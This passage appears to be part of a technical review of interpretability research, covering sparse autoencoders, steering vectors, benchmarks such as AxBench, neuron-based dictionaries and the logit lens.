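The errors shrink in larger spaces, where directions overlap less. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a single step of this kind can identify exactly which concepts are active if their directions are spread out well enough. With a suitable dictionary, this step works for every combination of up to roughly √d concepts, and for nearly all random combinations of up to roughly d/log m. The proofs assume that each concept is either on or off and that the correct dictionary is already known.

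*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI company Conjecture, tested whether training finds the dictionary. The team generated artificial activations from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They made some directions more common than others and let some occur together. An SAE recovered the original directions almost completely. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might find a different dictionary that reconstructed the data equally well. The method worked with dictionaries from one to eight times the true size and with penalties over almost a tenfold range.

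But when the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data well and still found the wrong directions. Real activations have no known directions to compare against, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary is right. The team tried indirect checks, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same features. On a small language model, the results differed enough from those on artificial data that the team called for more experiments. The artificial data had been built to satisfy the argument's assumptions, and it was unclear whether a language model satisfied them.

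### Udell's dictionaries for Pythia and Llama-2

Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers behind the Conjecture report, then supervised a team that trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of small open models. Their results persuaded Udell to replicate the work and extend it to Llama-2. For Pythia-70M (70 million parameters), Udell expanded the 512 dimensions of the residual stream to a dictionary of 5,120 features. Udell had been looking for a vector that would make models more truthful, so the activations came from prompts built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These prompts are a very small and narrow sample of text by the field's standards.

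Udell interpreted each feature by listing the tokens on which it was most active. The table includes both clear and unclear cases. It ends with an entry of Llama-2's raw activation vector for comparison.

| Where | Number | Most activating tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 1, feature | 1724 | Iceland, Finland, Ireland, Poland, Switzerland, Italy |
| Pythia-70M, layer 1, feature | 4762 | smallest, brightest, best, richest, largest |
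| Pythia-70M, layer 3, feature | 779 | Cro, stra, Cron, Bar, Knowledge, Crick |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 13, feature | 331 | program, intelligence, computer, artificial, I, Rob |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 13, feature | 18497 | lie, lies, lying, false, li, statements |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 13, raw entry | 2 | bus, Sund, top, marriage, ander, breakfast |

Feature 18497 is close to what Udell had been looking for. In Pythia, the first two layers after the embedding gave the clearest features, and those from later layers were more garbled. Udell suspected that each layer needs its own level of sparsity. For Llama-2, about 20 active features per activation seemed too few, so the published results use about 60. When Udell set the sparsity too high, the dictionaries' features tended to respond mainly to single tokens, such as "esthetic" in GPT-2.

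Some of this seems to have remained at 60. In the published list for Llama-2, more than thirty features have the start-of-text marker as their only top token, and at least eight have "entrepr", the beginning of "entrepreneur", ranked first.

In Pythia, only about 5% of the dictionary was ever active on the prompts, or roughly 250 features, about half the number of dimensions in the stream. The post suggests that a more representative dataset would in principle make it possible to list every concept in Pythia. But the method was meant to find more concepts than dimensions, and this experiment did not yet do so. The shortage may be due more to the TruthfulQA prompts than to the method, since a few hundred questions involve relatively few concepts.

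The comparison with raw entries is also a low bar, since individual entries of the residual stream have no special status.

### Scoring the features automatically

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), whose work Udell had replicated, made a broader comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activations from a large collection of varied text. A single graphics processor could train one in under an hour. To judge thousands of features, they used a procedure that OpenAI had developed for neurons earlier that year.

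1. Find the 20 text fragments on which a feature is most active, and show GPT-4 five of them, with the feature's strength at every token.
2. Ask GPT-4 for a short explanation of when the feature is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the strengths on ten other fragments, five where the feature is highly active and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the feature's score.

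The paper lists the first five features of one dictionary without selecting them. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A correlation of 0.55 means the predictions account for about 30% of the variation in the strengths. The highest score of the five was only 0.57, for a feature for the number 5 that also responds to names.

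On average, SAE features still scored much higher than individual entries of the stream, random directions or PCA components. Entries of the stream were no more interpretable than random directions, which supports the suspicion that they are easy to beat. The strongest alternative was independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. SAEs clearly beat it in the early layers of Pythia-70M but only matched it in layer 4, and they had little advantage over any method in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues point out that features in late layers may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

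The researchers also tested directly how features affect the model's predictions. For sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied feature strengths from that run into the original one. They needed to change fewer features than PCA components to bring the predictions equally close to those for Vanessa. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to matter. In another case, removing a feature that was active on apostrophes mainly lowered the probability of a following "s", as one would expect if the model uses the feature to write "let's".

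But the dictionaries missed a good deal that matters to the model. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A list of active features leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. As the researchers increased the penalty, accuracy fell smoothly, and no level of sparsity stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts. This fits poorly with the original argument, which treats the dictionary as something to discover.

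Anthropic reached similar results at about the same time in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The two papers made SAEs a leading method for reading activations, and much larger tests followed.

### Using the same dictionary to read and to steer

An SAE fits well with activation addition because each entry in its dictionary is a vector in the model's own activation space. To steer with feature i, one adds a multiple of its direction:

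h′ = h + c × fᵢ

This needs no contrasting prompts. We can also use the dictionary to analyse a vector that comes from a pair of prompts. If the SAE reconstructs both activations well, then

h₊ − h₋ ≈ Σ (a₊ᵢ − a₋ᵢ) fᵢ

where a₊ᵢ and a₋ᵢ are the strengths of feature i on the two prompts. "Love" minus "Hate" then becomes a list of everything in which the two activations differ, perhaps including spelling as well as sentiment. Someone could keep the sentiment features and drop the rest. Conmy and Nanda later tried this on GPT-2-XL and found that a single anger feature steered better than the original anger vector, although their results for weddings were mixed.

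Reading and steering can need different vectors, as the example with "cat" and "happy" showed. SAEs can keep the two separate because W holds the vectors for reading and f₁ to fₘ are the vectors for steering. Cunningham and colleagues used the same vectors for both, partly because they expected the two to be similar and partly to save memory. This worked well for the residual stream but sometimes did worse in MLP layers, where separate vectors kept more features in use.

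The dictionary provides candidate directions to add at a given layer, which partly answers Udell's original question. Their effects can still be unexpected, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found with the finance direction that promoted words about war.

### Where the words come from

An SAE does not return any words. For a given activation it might report feature 331 at strength 4.2, feature 18497 at 1.7, and some 58 others. To get a description, a person or a language model must first write a label for each feature. The inverse map is then

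G(h) = the labels of all features with aᵢ > 0, with their strengths

G(h) consists of labels written in advance, and each feature has the same label in every context. The labels also form a list rather than a sentence. If the active features are labeled "dog", "man" and "biting", the list doesn't show who bit whom unless the dictionary also has a feature for that.

Readers of Udell's post questioned the labels straight away. One said that top tokens weren't informative without their context, and suggested testing features on texts that people had already labelled, for example as calm or upset. Udell agreed that better techniques would reveal more, but thought it was already pretty obvious what two of the features in Llama-2 were doing. One had the top tokens "vs", "differently", "compared" and "greater", and the other had "I", "My" and "personally".

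A feature's list of top tokens can easily mislead, even when the feature's meaning seems obvious. If the top tokens are comparison words, the feature might respond to those particular words wherever they occur. It might track comparison in general, including in passages that contain none of the words. Or it might belong to a different process that happens to involve comparison words, such as completing discussions of shopping lists. All three kinds of feature would produce the same list of top tokens, but they would respond differently to other texts, and changing them would have different effects.

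This objection has held up well. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), an early post about the automatic scores, describes a feature labeled "the dollar sign symbol", with a score of 0.38. On a text with three prices, the feature's strength was 4.9 at the dollar sign, 3.7 at the euro sign and 5.5 at the pound sign, so "currency symbols" would have been a better label.

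High scores do not rule out such mistakes either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. The label is tested on five text fragments on which the neuron is highly active, all containing "2000", and five random fragments. If one fragment in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

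To check 300 real neurons in GPT-2-XL whose labels had scored at least 0.8, they then wrote new sentences to fit each label. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words and phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the cases where the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these neurons, higher-scoring labels were not more accurate. The study concerns neurons, which are probably harder to label than SAE features, but Cunningham and colleagues used nearly the same scoring procedure.

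Labelling features from examples and then scoring the predictions has since become standard for SAEs, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). As a stricter check, some researchers also have a language model write new texts from the label alone, then use the SAE to see whether those texts activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. Texts written to match the label did not activate the feature, which turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that some features, especially rare ones, stop activating when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning.

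It is hard to tell how many labels are good, because nobody has the correct ones. For *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters. Three experts each gave a final verdict on about a hundred features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this method, between 45 and 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others seemed to have no coherent pattern, so better labels would not help. These percentages are rough, since the classifier's results often differed from a reference set that one of the researchers compiled. A rule based on default cut-offs for the automatic scores accepted 58% of the incoherent features in that set as well explained.

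A label that looks right on its own can also mislead. One expert in the same study found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Someone who saw only the first feature's examples would reasonably label it "words beginning with 'sta'", and would then take its inactivity as evidence that the text contained no such word.

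More careful labelling can fix some of these errors. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to label new features without relying on examples. The method inserts a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model can then label features it was not trained on, including features from other SAEs.

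## Tests of sparse autoencoders and steering vectors (2024 to 2026)

One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder can describe activations is to give it a vector whose effect is already known. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector makes GPT-2-XL abusive, so its decomposition should include features related to anger, and those features should account for the abuse. In *Activation Steering with SAEs* (2024), Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind tried this with two of the vectors that Turner and colleagues published.

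### Decomposing the anger and wedding vectors

They trained SAEs with 131,072 features on GPT-2-XL's residual stream, with about 60 features active at a time. To judge a steering vector, they counted how many completions contained a word from a list for the concept, such as "idiot" for anger. They also measured the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on ordinary text with the vector added, to see how much the vector damaged its predictions. Stronger steering usually produces more of the concept and more damage, so they varied the coefficient and compared the trade-offs.

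GPT-2 splits "Anger" into "An" and "ger". On "ger", the most active feature made up 16% of the summed feature strengths, and both the texts that activated it and the words it promoted were related to anger. Adding this one feature to the prompt "I think you're" gave a better trade-off than the original steering vector. Most of the original vector was apparently unnecessary for producing angry text.

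The angriest completions required more than 30 times the feature's strength on "Anger", which put the model far outside its normal range, though it still wrote coherent sentences. The word list was also crude and missed "you're a fool" in one of the four completions in the post.

The wedding vector, the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", was harder to decompose. The SAE found many features with clear meanings, but most were about wording, such as "talk", "about", plurals and words ending in "-ly". Two wedding features had lengths of 63 and 37 at the word "weddings". A feature for spaces had a length of 64 at the space that padded the shorter prompt, so by this measure the padding contributed about as much as the larger wedding feature.

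When Conmy and Nanda kept only the features they could interpret, the resulting vector steered much worse than the original. Keeping the SAE's full reconstruction worked better, but it was still clearly worse than the original at medium strengths and only slightly better at low and high strengths. The most useful edit was to remove only the two main space features from the original vector, which improved the trade-off and got rid of some stray double spaces in the output. This edit doesn't require a good reconstruction, because whatever the SAE fails to capture stays in the vector.

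### Why an SAE can misdescribe a steering vector

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why feeding a steering vector directly into an SAE can produce a misleading list of features. SAEs learn from activations, but a steering vector computed as the difference between two activations can look very different from any single activation. A steering vector can also contain a meaningful negative amount of a concept, which an SAE cannot express.

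The first problem can be illustrated with made-up numbers. For feature i, with reading vector wᵢ and constant bᵢ, the encoder computes ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ). Suppose that all activations share a large common part m, and that wᵢ · m = 10 for a "love" feature. Training will then set bᵢ to about −10, so that the feature stays inactive on texts that aren't about love. The prompt "Love" adds 3 to the common part's 10, so the reading is 10 + 3 − 10 = 3. The steering vector is made by subtracting the activations for "Hate", which removes m and leaves a reading of 3 − 10 = −7. ReLU turns this into zero, so the love feature is missing from the list.

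The opposite error can also happen. If an unrelated feature has wᵢ · m = −6 and bᵢ = 6, its strength is zero on both prompts. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other cancels m, but the SAE still adds bᵢ, so the feature's strength on the difference is 6.

The second problem arises because ReLU never returns a negative number. If the steering vector is 3 × love − 2 × hate, the SAE must either omit the second term or approximate it with another feature that points away from hate. Running each prompt through the SAE separately and then subtracting the feature strengths avoids both problems, because each input is an ordinary activation and the difference between two strengths can be negative.

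Conmy and Nanda used this safer procedure for the wedding vector, and their results suggest that negative amounts matter in practice. They took the ten strongest features at each position of the positive prompt, then subtracted the top three or five features that were active only on the negative prompt. This improved the vector drastically. The subtracted features seemed to concern the word "constantly", and the researchers could not say why subtracting them helped.

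The safer procedure still discards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and researchers disagreed about how to measure the effect. When Conmy and Nanda replaced the activations at layer 20 with their SAE's reconstructions, GPT-2-XL's loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06. Setting the activations to zero instead raises the loss above 10, so the reconstructions avoid about 97.5% of the increase that zeroing causes. But the 0.18 rise also increases perplexity by about a fifth.

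*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) argued that such percentages hide how poor the reconstructions are. Bushnaq estimated that a language model with one of the best SAEs of the time inserted usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao, who also works on SAEs, basically agreed and called the comparison with zeroed activations misleading. Gao added that an SAE should also be judged by how well one can explain when its features are active. An SAE can reconstruct activations well but have features that are hard to explain, or the reverse.

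### Features from a production model

The strongest case for SAEs came from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

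Many features were more abstract than the ones for spaces and word endings in GPT-2-XL. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was most active on mentions of the bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. In several other languages, it was also the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge. It responded to images of the bridge too, even though the SAE was trained only on text.

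Another feature was active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. The team varied the input to find out what the feature represented. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on typos in English prose. They concluded that it represents a broad range of code errors, though probably not all of them.

To test what features do, the researchers clamped them, holding a feature's strength at a chosen value whatever the text. When they clamped the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped the code error feature at a high value, Claude made up an error message for code that had no bug. At a large negative value, Claude predicted what faulty code would have printed without the bug, and with a small change to the prompt it rewrote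 the code correctly.

These experiments are good evidence for the labels because the team had chosen the labels only from texts on which the features were active, and clamping the features could have had quite different effects. But the team picked features with straightforward interpretations for the demonstrations, and did not compare clamping with asking Claude to write about bridges.

The dictionaries also missed many concepts. About 65% of the features in the largest one were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million active features. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the data. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion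 active features.

A reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, though someone reading the labels would have to work this out. A larger dictionary can also divide a subject more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Equally reasonable SAEs can therefore produce quite different descriptions of the same activation.

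### AxBench: 500 concepts given in words

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how often SAEs work and whether something simpler would work better, which demonstrations like the Golden Gate Bridge one don't show. Given a concept described in words, a method has to recognise it from activations in the detection test and make the model express it in the steering test.

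The team used the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters, at two layers of each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept as positive training examples, and 72 responses from Gemma itself served as negative ones. The detection test also included harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a harder negative might mention a bank that lends money.

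The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept gets a higher score than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, Gemma answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

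score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, even for a fluent answer that follows the instruction perfectly but ignores the concept. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four layers. The figure for full finetuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

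| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning, LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Finetuning, all weights | – | 0.676 |
| Finetuning, LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
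| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the user's instruction. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. Difference of means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, much as contrastive activation addition does. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, trains a single direction to both detect the concept and steer toward it.

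SAEs did badly on both tests. The steering scores were very low, since a method that gave one perfect answer in ten and failed on the rest would score 0.2. The difference of means beat the SAE on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Prompting scores rose with model size, from about 0.71 to 1.07, while SAE scores hardly changed.

The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering. This is the same difference between reading and writing directions as in the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, now in a real model. ReFT-r1 does well on both tests with one direction, so a compromise is possible, but only if the direction is trained for both detection and steering.

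A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on the detection test, which suggests that the vocabulary of the generated passages gives away most of the answers. Detection scores above 0.9 are therefore weak evidence of how well a method captures a concept. In a harder version of the test, only about 1% of the passages contained the concept. The researchers measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that contain the concept) and recall (the share of passages containing the concept that are flagged). At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for SAEs.

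### How much of this is the labels' fault?

AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features and tests each feature on its own label. A feature with a wrong label fails the test even if it perfectly tracks something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns, and that this at least partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

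They also tried selecting features with the training examples instead of the labels, choosing the feature that best separated the positive passages from the negative ones. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary usually did contain a feature that could detect the concept, but selecting by label had picked the wrong one. This supports using SAEs as dictionaries but weakens the case for the inverse map, which depends on the labels to turn features into words.

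Choosing features from examples did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to the effect of amplifying it, so a feature chosen for detection won't necessarily steer well. Choosing features by the words they promote would be a fairer test of steering. AxBench did not include such a test, so its results may underestimate how well the best SAE feature steers.

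Even with the right feature, the SAE scored slightly lower at detection than the difference of means, which uses the same 144 examples and almost no computation. The supervised methods in the table all need someone to name a concept and collect examples of it, as Wu and colleagues point out, while an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for. AxBench cannot measure this advantage because it supplies the concepts. But if a user already knows the concept and wants to detect it or make the model write about it, the benchmark gives little reason to train an SAE.

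### HyperSteer: producing a vector from any description

A supervised vector also needs new examples and a new calculation for each concept. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), from a team that overlaps with AxBench's, removed this step by training a second network that takes a description and returns a steering vector. This second network is called a hypernetwork because its output is used as part of another network.

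The hypernetwork starts as a copy of Gemma 2 without some of its later layers. It reads a description s, such as an instruction to use C++ syntax, and a small MLP turns the vector at the last token into a steering vector. In the best version, the hypernetwork also has attention heads that look at Gemma's activations on the user's prompt x. The steering vector then depends on both:

Δ = H(s, x)

The researchers add Δ to Gemma's activations at layer 20 and train the hypernetwork to make Gemma more likely to produce a response that expresses the description. Gemma's weights stay fixed. The training data from AxBench covered about 16,000 descriptions, with 72 prompts each. The scores below use AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. The 500 "new" descriptions were not in the training data.

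| Method | New, 2B | New, 9B | Seen, 2B | Seen, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer, with Gemma's activations | 0.608 | 0.934 | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, with the text of the prompt | 0.480 | 0.760 | 0.547 | 0.842 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.373 | 0.633 | 0.512 | 0.751 |
| ReFT-r1 | – | – | 0.509 | 0.630 |

HyperSteer matched prompting on descriptions from its training data and reached 80 to 86% of prompting's score on new ones. It did better on new descriptions than ReFT-r1 did on the concepts ReFT-r1 was trained on. HyperSteer's performance on new descriptions rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training descriptions doubled, and it was still rising when the researchers ran out of descriptions.

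The version given only the description is the purest example of a forward map, since it turns a description into the same vector for every prompt. On the larger model, it scored 0.633 on new descriptions, about the same as ReFT-r1, which was trained separately for each concept. A general map from descriptions to useful vectors is therefore possible. But letting the vector depend on the prompt raised the score by half, which suggests that the best vector for a concept varies between prompts.

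The results cover only two small models and concepts taken from SAE labels, which the team wants to replace with more complex descriptions. The hypernetwork was trained only to make Gemma more likely to produce AxBench's example responses, not to find the directions in which Gemma itself represents a concept, so its vectors cannot serve as a dictionary for reading activations.

### What steering does to everything else

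AxBench checks only whether steered answers are fluent and relevant. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a much broader set of tests. It compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using AxBench's 500 concepts, and measured how steering affected general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. For each method, it increased the steering strength step by step and plotted how strongly the concept appeared against the average of eleven kinds of damage.

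On both models, no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. Several recent methods beat prompting on AxBench's score, partly because AxBench does not count some of their side effects. The strongest was A-PSR, which learns a steering direction and a gate that adjusts the strength for every token. In a comparison on 50 concepts with the smaller model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it also lowered the instruction-following rating by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

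The conclusion weights all eleven kinds of damage equally, so someone who cares about only one might rank the methods differently. Steering also has an advantage over prompting, because users can increase its strength continuously and express the concept more strongly if they accept the damage.

Steering worked less well in languages other than English. Yang and colleagues built the interventions from English examples, then gave the smaller model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. HyperSteer's effect on the concept rating stayed at 0.80, but its harm to instruction-following grew from 0.34 to 0.72 and the loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45. Prompting kept all of its overall improvement in these languages, while HyperSteer kept 57% and the difference of means 46%. The two SAE methods do not appear in this comparison, which left out methods that improved the overall score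 by less than 0.1 in English.

These tests favour prompting in one respect, because they use harmless concepts that the model will write about when prompted. Sun and colleagues give other reasons for steering, such as users bypassing the instructions in a prompt or models ceasing to follow them. Neither AxBench nor the newer suite compares the methods in those situations.

Some low-strength interventions improved the model's performance on unrelated tests, and reversing their direction removed or reversed the gain. A direction labelled with one concept evidently affects others as well. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) deliberately searched for vectors that behave strangely. Using gradient descent, Hewitt found a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on how strongly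 it is added. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third one.

Both results conflict with assumptions behind SAEs. An SAE treats a feature's strength as the amount of one concept, and a sum of features as a combination of their concepts. One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, since nothing shows that the model produces them while reading text. Hewitt replies that SAE features and averaged activations are hardly more natural, and challenges anyone who disagrees to define the difference. The objection still seems reasonable as a defense of SAE features at their usual strengths, which training fits to real activations. It is much weaker when someone multiplies a feature by 30, as in the anger experiment. A feature's effect at that strength may be a poor guide to its role in ordinary text.

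### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

A neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. If the MLP has n neurons with activations a₁ to aₙ and output vectors u₁ to uₙ, then

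MLP output = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

This is a sum of directions with strengths, like an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact, and it needs no training because the model already contains the whole dictionary. The question is whether the dictionary's entries have clear meanings and whether few enough of them matter at once.

Earlier evidence suggested that SAE features are easier to interpret than individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that language-model explanations predicted the features' activity much better than the neurons'. They also checked whether the SAE had merely rediscovered neurons, and found that for 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

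Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, which came partly from InceptionV1, an old image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but nearly all did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged. Cammarata, who worked on the original research, now attributes the confusing neurons mainly to design flaws and weak tools.

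Cammarata's essay reports an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), which summarizes the essay, about 90% of the neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa also reports Cammarata's finding that SAEs mostly learned copies of existing neurons. This seems to contradict the result from Claude, but the comparison depends on which activations the SAE was trained on. An SAE trained inside one MLP can easily copy that MLP's neurons, whereas Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of many layers. Cammarata presents the overall argument as a working hypothesis.

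Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, then published measurements on a newer Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations on every token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and describe each one. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage or a random text would activate the neuron.

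This is an easy test because, as Huang and colleagues pointed out, random texts rarely contain the near misses that would expose a slightly wrong description. The other tests were harder. The researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its real activations with ones a language model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The descriptions also helped in writing texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

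Many neurons still respond to seemingly unrelated texts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests that these neurons are easier to understand by their effects on the output. In Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, one neuron promotes the name "John" both in a text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in a text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

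*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether a model's own neurons can be used for detection and steering without extra training. An AI agent or a simple search chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. If the steering result holds up on benchmarks like AxBench, it would weaken the case for training an SAE to find steering vectors.

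It is less clear whether descriptions based on neurons can also be short. In the Goodfire experiment, the 8% of neurons that remained switched on still amounted to 320 per layer on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fell from 38% to 22% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. But the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold. If the trend continues, a complete list of active neurons will get longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a perfect label.

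The neurons also account only for what the MLPs add to the residual stream. The stream also contains the token's embedding and everything attention heads have brought in from other positions, so explaining a whole activation would require some other way to put those parts into words.

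## Reading activations with the model's own machinery (2020 to 2026)

Every language model has an unembedding step, which turns vectors into words by scoring possible next tokens. A researcher can also apply this step to a vector from any earlier layer. The method reads the whole residual stream, not only what the MLPs add, and needs no dictionary or labels.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on GPT models in 2020 and named it the logit lens, after the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. For an activation h from a middle layer, the calculation is

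p = softmax(U · N(h))

N is the model's final normalisation, and U is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Sorting p gives a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict next if its remaining layers did nothing.

Near the end of the model, few additions to the stream remain, so the vector already resembles the final one and the list usually makes sense. Further back it often doesn't. A made-up model with two dimensions and three tokens shows why. The rows of U are

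king = (1, 0)        river = (0, 1)        blue = (−1, 0)

Suppose a middle layer stores "king" along (0, 1) instead, and the activation there is (0, 2). The remaining layers add (2, −2), so the final activation is (2, 0). Without the normalisation, the scores are as follows.

| Vector | king | river | blue | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | river, 79% |
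| Last layer, (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 | king, 87% |

The logit lens can assign high probability to the wrong word because a middle layer doesn't have to use the same coordinates as the output layer.

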